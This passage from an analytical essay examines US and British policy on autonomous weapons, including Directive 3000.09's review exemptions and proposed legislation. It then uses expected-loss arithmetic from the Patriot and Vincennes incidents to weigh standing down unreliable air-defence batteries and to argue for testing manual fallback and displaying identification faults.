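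Other parts of the directive come closer to defining an operating envelope. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and operator training. The organisation that owns it must watch for changes in the operating environment that require more testing. Controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself, which the tactical director in White's case needed to know. The directive does not specify who checks a unit at the time of use, or what the unit loses if it fails the check.

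A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is put into use. Among other things, they must verify that its design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. But the directive exempts supervised systems that defend staffed bases, ships and other platforms against attacks that come very quickly or in large numbers, provided they target equipment rather than people. Patriot guarding a base and Aegis guarding its own ship seem to qualify.

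The exemption covers only the senior review, so these defensive systems still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. But it removes the most explicit check on the danger to friendly and civilian aircraft. The testing rule mentions adaptive enemies but not friendly traffic. If the Pentagon moves a weapon that passed the senior review into a substantially different environment, outside the scope of its approval, officials must review it again. An exempt defensive system does not need this further review when it moves from the open ocean to a busy strait.

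In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. By early December there was no clear public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to assess.

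CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the Pentagon treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. That would direct more attention to how computers classify aircraft, the step where the first error in the Tornado shootdown occurred.

A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the existing review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would also require fail-safes for manual control, adequate monitoring data for operators and a collection of reports on failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific, and the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, and stricter testing rules would have less effect with fewer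 people to enforce them.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI gives a system's users more responsibility for checking that it is still within its approved domain. The American directive assigns monitoring mainly to the organisation that owns the weapon, so that it can decide whether more tests are needed. The British approach would be more useful to a battery that loses its link overnight, but it covers only systems with AI. The American directive covers automated weapons of any kind, including those that compare tracks with fixed criteria, as Patriot did in 2003.

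Both are departmental policies, which a government can change much more easily than a treaty. Human Rights Watch wants national law and a new treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A treaty could also bind the allies who supplied a third of the batteries in 2003, if they joined it, but someone would still have to find the missing codes.

### The cost of standing down

In a memo dated 5 November 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The order accounts for the fact that holding fire can also kill people, but a fair comparison would need an equally careful record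 of the risks of firing.

Similarly, under Directive 3000.09's definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing mistaken attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets".

Patriot's record strongly supports this argument. In the 2003 war, its crews killed three airmen and stopped at least eight ballistic missiles. If those missiles would have killed more than three-eighths of a person each on average, standing down every battery for the whole war would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Any missile likely to hit an occupied camp would easily exceed that threshold.

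A battery outside its operating envelope is more dangerous to friendly aircraft than an average one. Suppose it is *k* times as likely to make a mistaken shot, and that neighbouring batteries can stop a share *g* of the missiles this battery would have stopped. Standing it down loses as many lives as it saves when each missile that gets through kills 3*k*/(8(1 − *g*)) people. This assumes missiles and friendly aircraft are spread evenly among the batteries, and counts only lives.

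| Risk of a mistaken shot, compared with an average battery | Break-even deaths per missile, no help from neighbours | Break-even deaths per missile, neighbours stop half |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 25 times as high | 9 | 19 |
| 100 times as high | 38 | 75 |

Sixty batteries fired two mistaken shots in 30 days, so a battery 100 times as prone to mistaken shots as the average would fire one about every nine days. Even that battery should keep defending a crowded camp if it has no neighbouring batteries and a missile might kill more than 38 people, but it should stand down if it guards a nearly empty stretch of desert.

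Permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles needs a separate calculation. Suppose each such missile would kill ten people if Patriot didn't stop it, and Patriot would stop them all. Taking the permission away from all 60 batteries would have saved the two men in the Tornado, but a single Iraqi anti-radiation missile would then have killed ten people. Now suppose five batteries had failed their daily check and accounted for all the risk of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. Restricting only those five would have saved the same two men, and one Iraqi missile fired at a random battery would have killed an average of 0.8 people. The case for strict limits is therefore much stronger when a check can identify the dangerous batteries.

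A similar estimate supports Crowe's decision to send the cruiser. If planners had thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that it would shoot down an airliner with 290 people aboard, the expected loss would have been 2.9 lives. The attack on the Stark killed 37. Sending the cruiser would have been worth the risk if it had at least about an 8 percent chance of preventing an equally deadly attack. Planners in 1988 had not measured either probability, but Crowe could reasonably have thought the danger from Silkworms was above 8 percent.

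But this calculation compares sending the ship with leaving it at home. Getting flight information from civil controllers, or asking the Sides for a second opinion, would have reduced the risk to airliners while keeping the cruiser in place. These checks would have caused some delay, but a captain could have limited them to aircraft and remained free to fire at once at an incoming Silkworm.

### Testing the fallback and showing the breach

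Many of these limits require a person to take over from the computer. That is safe only if the person can do the job, so manual operation needs its own tests and operating envelope. A crew who perform well in automatic mode may be too slow in semi-automatic mode, especially if they rarely practise it.

The limit might be a number of targets. If a crew need 30 seconds for each target and have three minutes between detection and the last moment they can fire, they can handle six, one after another. At 60 seconds each, they can handle three. To be 95 percent confident that a crew miss fewer than one missile in ten, testers would need to see them stop 30 in a row at the busiest pace the fallback allows. The trial should also include friendly aircraft that look like missiles, because otherwise a crew could pass by firing at everything.

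If a soldier finds a fault at the morning check, the crew have hours to prepare for manual operation. But if an interlock reveals the same fault while a missile symbol is approaching, they have to take over and understand the situation within seconds, which Hawley thought people do badly. Interlocks should therefore back up the daily check and rarely have to act.

Patriot crews now get some preparation for this. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching soldiers how to query the system's classifications. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted Patriot could be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

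Even a well-trained crew cannot fall back to manual operation if they do not know that a limit has failed. The Gettysburg's watch, for example, did not know about the ship's IFF faults. The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", which should include the state of the links and codes as well as whether the launchers are ready. The best place for this information is beside the target's symbol, where the person about to fire is already looking.

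Faults that give no warning are harder to show, but a gap in the normal flow of IFF replies can help reveal them. Suppose a ship or battery receives friendly replies at random times, averaging about one a minute. The chance of five minutes passing without one is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent. A clock showing the time since the last reply would soon reveal that the equipment had stopped receiving or displaying replies. It would not reveal a single silent transponder like the Tornado's, because other aircraft would still be replying.

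The clock might not have helped the Gettysburg's watch either. They believed that all the friendly jets had landed, so a long silence would have seemed normal. Their screen would also have needed a count, sent by the carrier, of the aircraft that still had to land on it.
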